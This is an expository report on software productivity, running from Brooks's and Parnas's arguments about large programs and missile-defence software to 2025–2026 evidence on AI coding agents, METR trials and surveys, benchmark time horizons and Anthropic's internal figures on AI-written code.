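The ten-year forecast seems to have held. At the 2007 panel, Brooks said that no single technique had brought a tenfold gain by 1996 and that he doubted any had since, though object-oriented programming, which builds programs from self-contained units of data and code, came closest (InfoQ printed his remarks). The software engineer Daniel Berry quotes the call for papers for a 2002 workshop as saying there was "no proof and no evidence" that object-oriented methods had raised productivity at all. In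 *From Play-In Scenarios to Code* (2001), Harel said that research since 1992 supported his optimism, and proposed a way to turn users' acted-out examples into a finished program. But nobody had a reliable measure of productivity. On the same panel as Brooks, Martin Fowler, playing a werewolf that represented failed projects, was pleased that people could not run sensible experiments to compare techniques. Even without reliable measurements, people would probably have noticed a tenfold gain, though they might have missed a twofold one.

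### Packaged software, libraries and open source

Brooks thought the mass market for software was the most important long-run trend. He argued that if *n* customers use copies of the same program, its developers are in effect *n* times as productive. In the 1950s and 1960s, companies resisted packaged payroll and stock-control programs because they thought their needs were too specialised. By the 1980s they were buying such programs, although the packages had changed little and business needs had become more varied.

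Brooks attributed the shift to packaged software to the falling price of hardware. A company that paid $2 million for a computer in 1960 could add a custom payroll program for $250,000, an eighth of the computer's price. For a company with a $50,000 office computer, the same program would have cost five times as much as the machine, so it bought a package and changed its payroll procedures to fit. The buyer avoided much of the work of specifying the software by accepting someone else's specification. Ivan Selin, who ran a software company, objected that customers also saw packages as easier to customise than before, and Brooks later agreed that he had underestimated this.

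Output per programmer doesn't measure the gain from packaged software. Suppose ten programmers spend a year writing an accounting package of 100,000 lines. Their output is 10,000 lines each whether one company buys the package or a thousand do. If a thousand buyers would each have written a simpler program of 10,000 lines, the package has saved 10 million lines, or a thousand programmer-years at the same rate. That is an upper limit, since many buyers would have gone without. Measured output can even fall when a company buys a package, because its own programmers may spend months connecting it to other systems and write very little code.

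Spreadsheets extended the gain to more people. Brooks noted that people routinely used them for jobs that would once have needed a custom COBOL program, and figures for programmers' output exclude that work too.

Companies found it harder to reuse parts of programs than whole ones. In Brooks's 1995 review, Jones estimates that experienced programmers reused their own code for about 30 per cent of a new program, and that company-wide schemes aimed for 75 per cent. Reaching that target would cut new code from 70 lines in every hundred to 25, a 2.8-fold productivity gain if reuse took no extra effort. But Yourdon thought a reusable component took twice the effort of an ordinary one, and Brooks thought it took three times as much.

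Suppose a reusable component takes three times the usual effort to write, and each project that adopts it spends a fifth of the usual effort on finding, learning and fitting it. The total effort for *n* projects is 3 + 0.2*n*, compared with *n* if each project writes its own. Reuse saves effort from the fourth project onwards, or from the third if the component takes only twice the usual effort to write. A manager with a single deadline has little reason to put in the extra effort of making a component reusable.

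Mathematical software was an exception. Van Snyder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory explained to Brooks that such code is very hard to write, and that standard mathematical terms make it easy to find and describe. Mathematicians had also published algorithms in journals for years. Open-source projects extend that practice to whole programs by publishing source code under licences that let anyone use and change it. Users do not have to buy the code, but they still have to find it, understand it and fit it to their needs. General-purpose code also contains much that any one user does not need, such as Linux's drivers for other people's hardware.

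Commercial software packages may have made company-wide reuse schemes look worse than they were. DeMarco suggested that the parts most worth reusing had been general functions such as databases, which companies could by then buy.

### From writing code to specification, integration and maintenance

As a rough illustration, suppose a program took 100 days to write in machine language and a high-level language cut that to 20. If half of the remaining work is accidental, as Brooks estimated in 1995, the other ten days are essential, and they were also part of the original 100. The essential share has grown from a tenth of the job to half, although the amount of essential work hasn't changed. A perfect tool for expressing designs could now save only ten days, compared with the 80 saved by the high-level language.

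These proportions combine a general impression with one man's opinion, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They suggest that languages and tools removed perhaps four fifths or more of the labour of writing a given program, and that deciding what to write then became the main limit. Total labour still grew, as the employment figures show, because people wanted so much more software.

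Better languages do little to shorten specification, because customers often don't know what they want until they have tried a version. Brooks thought they could not specify a modern program completely and correctly in advance. Berry examined a range of programming methods and found that each has a step so painful that programmers habitually avoid or postpone it, usually the step that handles changing requirements.

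Reusing software added integration work. Boehm and colleagues reported that projects combining several large commercial packages often took four to five times the planned money and time. Their cost model also shows why integration matters more as programs grow. At 100,000 lines, a project that neglects its architecture and main risks needs 1.38 times the effort of one that settles them early. At a million lines, it needs 1.63 times the effort, a larger difference than that between the best and worst tools.

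Some of the new work was accidental in Brooks's sense. By 1995 there were libraries with more than 3,000 classes, or reusable units, many of which needed ten or twenty settings. Brooks compared learning such a library to learning the vocabulary of a language. According to InfoQ, Thomas complained in 2007 that the frameworks programmers built on were changing too fast for average teams to keep up. The accidental share of the work can therefore rise again, leaving more for later tools to remove.

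Successful programs also need maintenance for as long as people use them. Brooks's reasons were that users keep finding new purposes for a program and that a good program outlives the computer it was written for. Productivity figures that stop at delivery leave this work out. Parnas gave the 2007 panel the example of two programmers who solve the same problem, one with 2,000 lines in two days and the other with 500 lines in three. By lines per day the first is six times as productive, but whoever maintains that program has four times as much code to understand.

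## Case histories of very large systems

Cost models and line counts come mostly from finished programs. Projects that failed, or that critics said nobody could finish, are better evidence of where a ceiling might be. The most carefully argued forecast of failure was about a missile shield.

### Parnas's case against missile-defence software

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), needed computers to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct the weapons. David Parnas, who called automatic programming a euphemism, sat on the panel that advised on the computing until he resigned in June 1985. He had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and had not objected to defence research before. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*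 (Parnas, 1985) gives his reasons for resigning in eight short essays.

He began by explaining why programs are harder to test than bridges. Engineers can trust a bridge after testing it with a few loads, because a slightly different load has only a slightly different effect, but a slightly different input to a program can trigger completely different instructions. Computer chips have the same problem, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively. Programs seldom have such repetition, so programmers work by trial and error, and companies release a program once new errors are turning up slowly enough.

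Parnas gave six reasons why trial and error would not work for SDI:

1. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change these on the day of battle.
2. An attack would knock out an unpredictable part of the computer network. Programs had coped with failures only when the failures were predictable, rare and independent of each other, and when the system had spare capacity and flexible deadlines.
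3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. No large system had ever gone into service without such tests.
4. The war would end before anyone could correct the software. The Navy, by contrast, flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to make changes.
5. The program would have to meet absolute deadlines, although nobody could work out the heaviest load in advance.
6. The system would be larger than any before it, and would connect many sensors and weapons whose own software kept changing.

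Only the last reason is about size. The others are about reliability and would apply to a much smaller program with the same job. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued that people would never trust the system because they could not verify it by using it, and that the country could not give up nuclear deterrence for a shield it did not trust. This claim is narrower than saying the software would fail.

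Parnas also doubted that new techniques would help. The rule-based AI of the time produced programs whose behaviour was hard to predict. The mathematical proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and SDI had no trustworthy specification to prove its software against. He wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect another 20 years of research to change this.

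### The replies, and what the United States built

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in a 1985 draft, *Computing for SDI*, that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. This is a good answer to the claim that complexity alone makes software untrustworthy, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing specification, since a program can meet its specification and still mistake a new kind of decoy for a warhead.

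The two sides also debated at MIT (Bowyer, 2002). Danny Cohen, who chaired the SDI panel, and Charles Seitz argued for the project against Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. One possible answer to Parnas is to divide the shield into parts that work almost independently. Engineers could then test each part, and losing some would not disable the rest.

How much this helps depends on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose an enemy launches 1,000 warheads at three layers of defence, each of which misses 10 per cent of the warheads that reach it. If the misses are independent, about one warhead gets through (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three layers rely on the same mistaken assumption about decoys, they may all miss the same 100. Parnas's first two reasons suggest that such a shared mistake is a serious possibility.

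The United States never built the shield Reagan described. It later deployed much smaller defences against a limited number of missiles. Engineers can test these defences by firing missiles at them, though they still have to guess which decoys an enemy would use. Parnas's forecast held for its full 20 years, but that is weak evidence of a ceiling because nobody ever tried to finish the software for the original plan. The programme shrank after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

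### One-off systems and packaged software

Parnas had more direct evidence from his own project. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to build a second version of an existing Navy program, using the methods academics recommended, so that they could compare the two. They expected this to take two to four years, but the project was still unfinished in 1985. His team had written complete and precise requirements, but had not yet shown that the methods would produce reliable code within the computer's time and memory limits. Parnas concluded that even good methods depend on experience with similar systems. At Garmisch, Edward David had likewise found that projects overran most when they involved new concepts.

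A much larger one-off system failed in Britain. In 2002 the government launched the National Programme for IT to bring electronic patient records and other shared systems to England's National Health Service. In 2011 it announced that it was dismantling the programme, though some parts stayed in use. Randell, who edited the Garmisch report, wrote a critique of the programme. Such a system has no exact specification to test against, because whether it works depends on how thousands of doctors and nurses want to use it.

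Randell observed that packaged software has often done better than such one-off systems, and Parnas's account of trial and error suggests why. Suppose a program contains a thousand errors, each of which causes a failure at one installation in a thousand every year. The owner of a single system has about one failure a year, nearly always from a different error. A company with 100,000 customers receives about 100 reports of each error in the first year, so it can find and fix most of them for everyone.

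The contrast may also look sharper than it is. Customers abandon a bad package quietly, whereas a failed government system leads to public inquiries.

### A C compiler written by 16 agents

AI agents can now do a lot of trial and error without people. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three families of processors, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most of the standard suites.

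While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got around this by writing a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the bug was in the files Claude's compiler had handled. This let the agents go back to fixing different bugs in different files. Checking code had replaced writing it as the bottleneck, and most of Carlini's own effort went into tests and feedback like this, because the agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests were even slightly inaccurate.

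Near the end, new features and fixes often broke parts that had worked. Carlini added stricter automatic tests, but still could not get the agents to remove several of the compiler's limitations. One piece of Linux's start-up code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the version produced by Claude's compiler took more than 60, so the compiler used GCC for that part. Even with all its optimisations switched off, GCC also produced more efficient programs than Claude's compiler did. Carlini judged that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

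This resembles the trouble with OS/360, where each release required programmers to rework more of the existing system. But the limit Carlini found applied to one model. Opus 4 models before Claude Opus 4.5 had barely been able to write a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 had written one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thought AI had automated implementation, making design and stewardship more important. A C compiler needs less original design than most large programs because people have been writing C compilers for decades.

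### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

METR and the research group Epoch AI built a test called MirrorCode to find out how large a program AI can write on its own. An AI agent gets documentation, sample tests and an existing program that it can run but whose code it cannot see. It has to write a new program that gives exactly the same output. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden so that an agent cannot pass by storing the right answers.

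Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 466* that agents reproduced 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once. One was pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. Four more had runs that passed over 99 per cent of the tests. Agents had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

The best-known result is for gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251. Strictly, it failed, because its best versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, which was about an obscure command.

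A long program is hard to get entirely right. If an agent has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of passing each of 1,000 tests, it has only a 37 per cent chance of passing them all (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). A missing case matters more in a missile shield, where it could kill the operator, than in gotree, where most users would never notice it.

Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56 per cent, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, while the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent. A METR staff member commented under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that progress was so fast that models had solved much of the test before it was ready. The models had probably seen some of the original code in training, but memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results, because they rebuilt several programs that showed no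 sign of it and failed on others that showed signs of it.

Models can fail even when they have an existing program to copy. Vals AI's *Code Migration* tests whether models can translate programs, such as old business software in COBOL, into another language without changing what the programs do. The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 67.7 per cent.

### Proofs of tens of millions of lines

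The largest things AI agents have written are mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In September 2026 dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It has 13 million lines and, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, took 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician had a five-year grant for the same job.

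The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and no longer worked together well. They succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared map of theorem statements, which showed what remained to be proved and how the results depended on each other. Anthropic repeated the feat in November. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a formalisation of the proof took 30 hours.

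The company Axiom Math completed an even longer proof in October. Its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians had written the original proof, in more than 500 articles. The new version has 43.1 million lines. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments and many minor corrections. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the agents proved with a different argument.

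These proofs are over a hundred times as long as the compiler, partly because the Fermat project used a stronger model and about 43 times as many output tokens, the units of text a model writes. Proofs are also easier to extend. Once Lean has checked a theorem, an agent can use it without knowing how it was proved, and adding a new theorem cannot make an old one false. In a compiler, a change to one feature can alter the output for thousands of programs. Linux's drivers are also partly independent of one another, which helped Linux keep growing.

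The proofs also undermine one of Parnas's arguments. He thought long, complex proofs were unreliable if nobody but the author had read them, which was reasonable when people had to check most of them. Lean checks all 43 million lines. Parnas's other worry, that the specification may be wrong, still applies. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

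Anthropic checked its statement of the theorem against the one in Lean's main library. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. In Buzzard's view, the proof by Axiom's agents is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

### Specifications and cheap checks

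The cases differ in whether the builders had an exact specification, and in whether a computer could cheaply check the result.

| Case | Exact specification | Cheap automatic check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI | No | No | Never built as planned |
| Parnas's Navy program | Yes | No | Unfinished after eight years |
| National Programme for IT | No | No | Government dismantled it |
| Claude's C compiler | Mostly | Yes | Builds Linux, but new changes broke old features |
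| MirrorCode | Yes | Yes | Agents matched 17 of 25 programs perfectly |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | Yes | Complete in 11 days |
| Finite simple groups | Yes, with long definitions | Yes | Complete in 24 days |

The pattern is striking, but we can't separate the effect of an easy check from the effect of AI agents, because agents worked on all the cases with an easy check and people worked on all the others, decades earlier in two of the three. An easy check also isn't enough by itself. A computer can easily measure how fast a compiled program runs, yet the C compiler did badly on that measure. An exact specification isn't always necessary either. With packaged software, customers can find the errors, which works if errors are tolerable and the company can keep fixing them.

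The successful cases all have a way to find mistakes quickly and try again. Some AI research has this too. For example, an engineer who wants to speed up training code without changing its results can test both the speed and the results automatically. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a new research direction is worth a year's work, so success at compilers and proofs is weaker evidence about that part of AI research.

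### Why these cases give no success rate

Like the surviving programs in the growth studies, these successes do not show how often similar attempts fail. Calculating a success rate requires counting every attempt, including unannounced ones. Anthropic disclosed that its first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, but did not say how many there were. Companies also choose projects they expect to work or to impress people.

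MirrorCode does count attempts, but its programs are not a random sample of software, and its results are still easy to misread. If each run has a 20 per cent chance of success, ten independent runs have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). Agents may therefore still fail most of the time on a program they have rebuilt perfectly once.

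## Experiments and surveys on AI coding tools

A randomised trial counts failures as well as successes, because the researchers fix the list of tasks before anyone attempts them. In an early trial of an AI coding tool, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, took 56 per cent less time than those who could not, a coding uplift of about 2.3.

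Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, cite this result but point out that the task was unlike most programming work and probably resembled much of the model's training data. They also criticise studies of real work, which found gains of 14 to 51 per cent by counting lines of code, commits or proposed changes. AI can raise all these counts without anyone getting more done, if it writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

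### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Becker and colleagues ran a trial at METR between February and June 2025. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on in a project they knew well, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

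Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but felt as though it had taken 80. This is a coding uplift of 0.84, which the developers believed was 1.25. Outside experts made even less accurate forecasts, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent. The developers' forecasts were a fair guide to which tasks would take longest, so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than time in general.

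Prechelt's data implied that an experiment comparing two groups of 11 programmers would usually miss an effect smaller than 40 per cent. METR could detect smaller effects because it had each developer work under both conditions and adjusted for the forecast difficulty of each task. The adjustment mattered because the tasks in the AI condition happened to be slightly harder, and the raw averages differed by 34 per cent. The confidence interval still ran from 2 to 39 per cent.

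Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to prompt the AI, wait for it and review what it produced. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. In this setting, checking and correcting the AI's work took more time than the AI saved. AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best.

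Developers also produced 47 per cent more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. Since the work took 19 per cent longer, they wrote roughly 24 per cent more lines per hour actually worked (1.47/1.19 ≈ 1.24). Someone who measured productivity in lines of code would have concluded that AI made these developers about a quarter more productive. Some of the extra code may have been useful, because a few developers said that AI led them to do more than the task required.

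Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from experts working on large, familiar programs. They thought AI might well speed people up on new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to change the result. The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measurement of AI tools, but it is still the best evidence on how well people judge their own speed.

### Developers who would not work without AI

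METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

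METR thinks these figures are probably a lower bound, because the trial missed many of the tasks and people that AI helped most. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

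A few such tasks can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47 per cent. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

The data don't guarantee the lower bound, which is METR's judgement. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken, which could bias the result in either direction. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some people may have declined to take part because of the pay. Reluctance to work without AI is weak evidence that AI speeds developers up, since some developers in the first trial said that work took less effort with AI. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models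 speed developers up materially, and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

Trials also lag behind the tools. The second trial took about six months from start to publication, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Better AI also makes trials more expensive, because researchers have to pay someone to do each comparison task without it. If AI cuts a 20-hour task to 2 hours, about nine tenths of the paid time goes to people working without AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials with set tasks, which developers couldn't withhold but which would be less realistic. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would help with the problem of withheld tasks, but even more developers would probably refuse to take part.

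### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys are quicker and cheaper to run than experiments. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more value they produced with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording.

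Both answers can be right. Suppose AI cuts a researcher's usual work from 40 hours a week to 30, and the researcher spends the other ten building interactive charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 120 hours, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as 20 hours of the usual work, the researcher has produced 1.5 times as much value as before. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for AI R&D, and advises AI companies that survey their own staff to ask about value.

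Value is harder to estimate, however. METR asked people how many months they would have needed to match last month's work without AI, and what fraction of that work's value they would have produced in the same month without it. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the second, but the two sets of answers were noticeably inconsistent. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

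The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those keen on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made their estimates more realistic or led them to overcorrect.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed a broader group of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The survey was a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, and Google sells AI tools to scientists. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and they reported saving almost seven hours a week on average. Someone who works 40 hours a week would then need about 47 hours to do the same work without AI, a speedup of about 1.2 times. The scientists put most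 of the saved time back into research.

Nearly half of the surveyed scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. The scientists also reported spending substantial time checking AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that AI has moved the bottleneck towards physical experiments and validation.

A laboratory's backlog can grow even when AI speeds up its research. If a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test eight, and now has twenty and tests twelve, its backlog grows four times as fast even though it tests 50% more ideas. The survey cannot show how often this happens, because it covered the backlog but not the number of finished experiments. The result also applies only partly to AI research, where most experiments run on computers and the limit may be computing power instead of laboratory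 work.

### Felt and measured speed

The results are easier to compare as multiples. A multiple of 2 means that work takes half as long or, for measures of value, that people produce twice as much.

| Evidence | Tools used | Multiple | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot trial | Published 2023 | 2.3 | One simple task |
| METR's first trial, measured | Early 2025 | 0.84 | Experts on familiar code |
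| METR's first trial, developers' belief | Early 2025 | 1.25 | Memory and optimism |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | Late 2025 | 1.2 | Missing tasks |
| METR's second trial, new developers | Late 2025 | 1.04 | Missing tasks and people |
| METR's survey, speed | Early 2026 | 3 | Includes less valuable work |
| METR's survey, value | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | Hard to estimate |
| Scientists' survey, hours saved | 2026 | About 1.2 | Self-reported hours |

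The self-reports are mostly higher than the measurements from real work, but most of the self-reports concern later tools and different people. The first METR trial is the only study METR knows of that compares people's beliefs with their measured performance on the same tasks, and its developers thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. The survey respondents may have made a similar mistake. Looking back, they estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way and AI was slowing its developers down.

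In that trial, developers overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25/0.84). If people in 2026 overestimated by the same factor, the actual gain in speed would be twofold rather than threefold, which is still large. But nobody has repeated the comparison with newer tools, and the error may have grown or shrunk.

The METR trial shows that experienced people can be confident of a gain when there is none. Older impressions of programming tools, such as Yourdon's and Jones's, may have been about right, but this finding affects how much weight they deserve.

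### The length of task that AI can do

Researchers can rerun a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, whenever a new model comes out. METR's best-known benchmark result is the "time horizon", which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, and the AI may be much faster or slower. METR times people on the tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve to its success rate. In its usual form the curve is:

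chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is five hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 83 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of five-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 20-hour tasks. Because a model with a five-hour horizon still fails on some short tasks, a stricter threshold is more useful to people who need reliable work. At 80 per cent success, this model's horizon is an hour and a quarter.

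METR (2026) updated its estimates in January using 228 tasks. The horizon had grown from under four minutes for versions of GPT-4 to 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every three months since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the latest models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months.

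Forecasters have been underestimating this growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March it was about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecast that growth would probably slow to its earlier rate in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. The November figure shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

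*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the trend, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth after GPT-4 may reflect this easier range, but recent models are well past it.

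*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people. A systematic error of a plausible size could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but every variation tested changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that varied with task length would change the growth rate. METR may, for example, have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

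### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they can do nearly all of it. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model failed so few tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but having three experts each complete a one-month task takes three months of expert work, and a newer model may be out by the time they finish.

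Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement, in its latest attempt to keep up with improving models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matches the case histories, where AI agents did best when a computer could check the answer. Judgement tasks are also slow to score, because someone has to read each answer and people may disagree about it.

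Benchmarks can also overstate what AI does in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam used estimates derived from a separate index of AI capabilities for the extrapolated horizons, which METR did not measure directly.

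METR saw one cause of such gaps in 2025, when it tried AI agents on some of the projects from its first trial. The agents often got the main part of a task working but left out important tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. Their work would have passed an automatic test of the main function, but a developer still had to finish it before it could be added to the project.

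## Observations inside AI companies

AI companies can see things that trials and benchmarks don't measure, such as how much of their code AI writes and how fast their unreleased models improve, but they choose what to publish. The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic, which released figures on its own work in June and September 2026 and let METR examine internal data between August and October.

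### Eight times as much code

Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company first released its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 it was more than 80 per cent. Company leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of the code Claude wrote and because other automatic tools produced some of the remaining code.

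The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount was flat from 2021 through 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own.

Nearly all of the increase came from Claude. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude writes 80 per cent of the 800, it accounts for 640 of the 700 extra lines. If it writes 90 per cent, the engineer writes 80 lines a day, fewer than in 2024.

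Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The developers in METR's first trial also wrote more lines per hour with AI, but they finished their tasks more slowly. Anthropic does not reward staff for lines of code, though, so they have little reason to pad their code. METR researcher Kwa has used the eightfold figure to model researcher uplift.

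In a March 2026 poll that measured output more directly, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimates should exclude the extra, less valuable work that can inflate reported speedups. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

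Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was about as good by May 2026, though some disagreed. Anthropic expects that once the quality is equal, its engineers will stop writing code and only review it. If they cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, review will limit the pace of AI development. Claude now also checks every proposed code change. When Anthropic ran this check on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, which would relieve human reviewers of some work but still leave most of those bugs to be found another way.

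### Running experiments and choosing them

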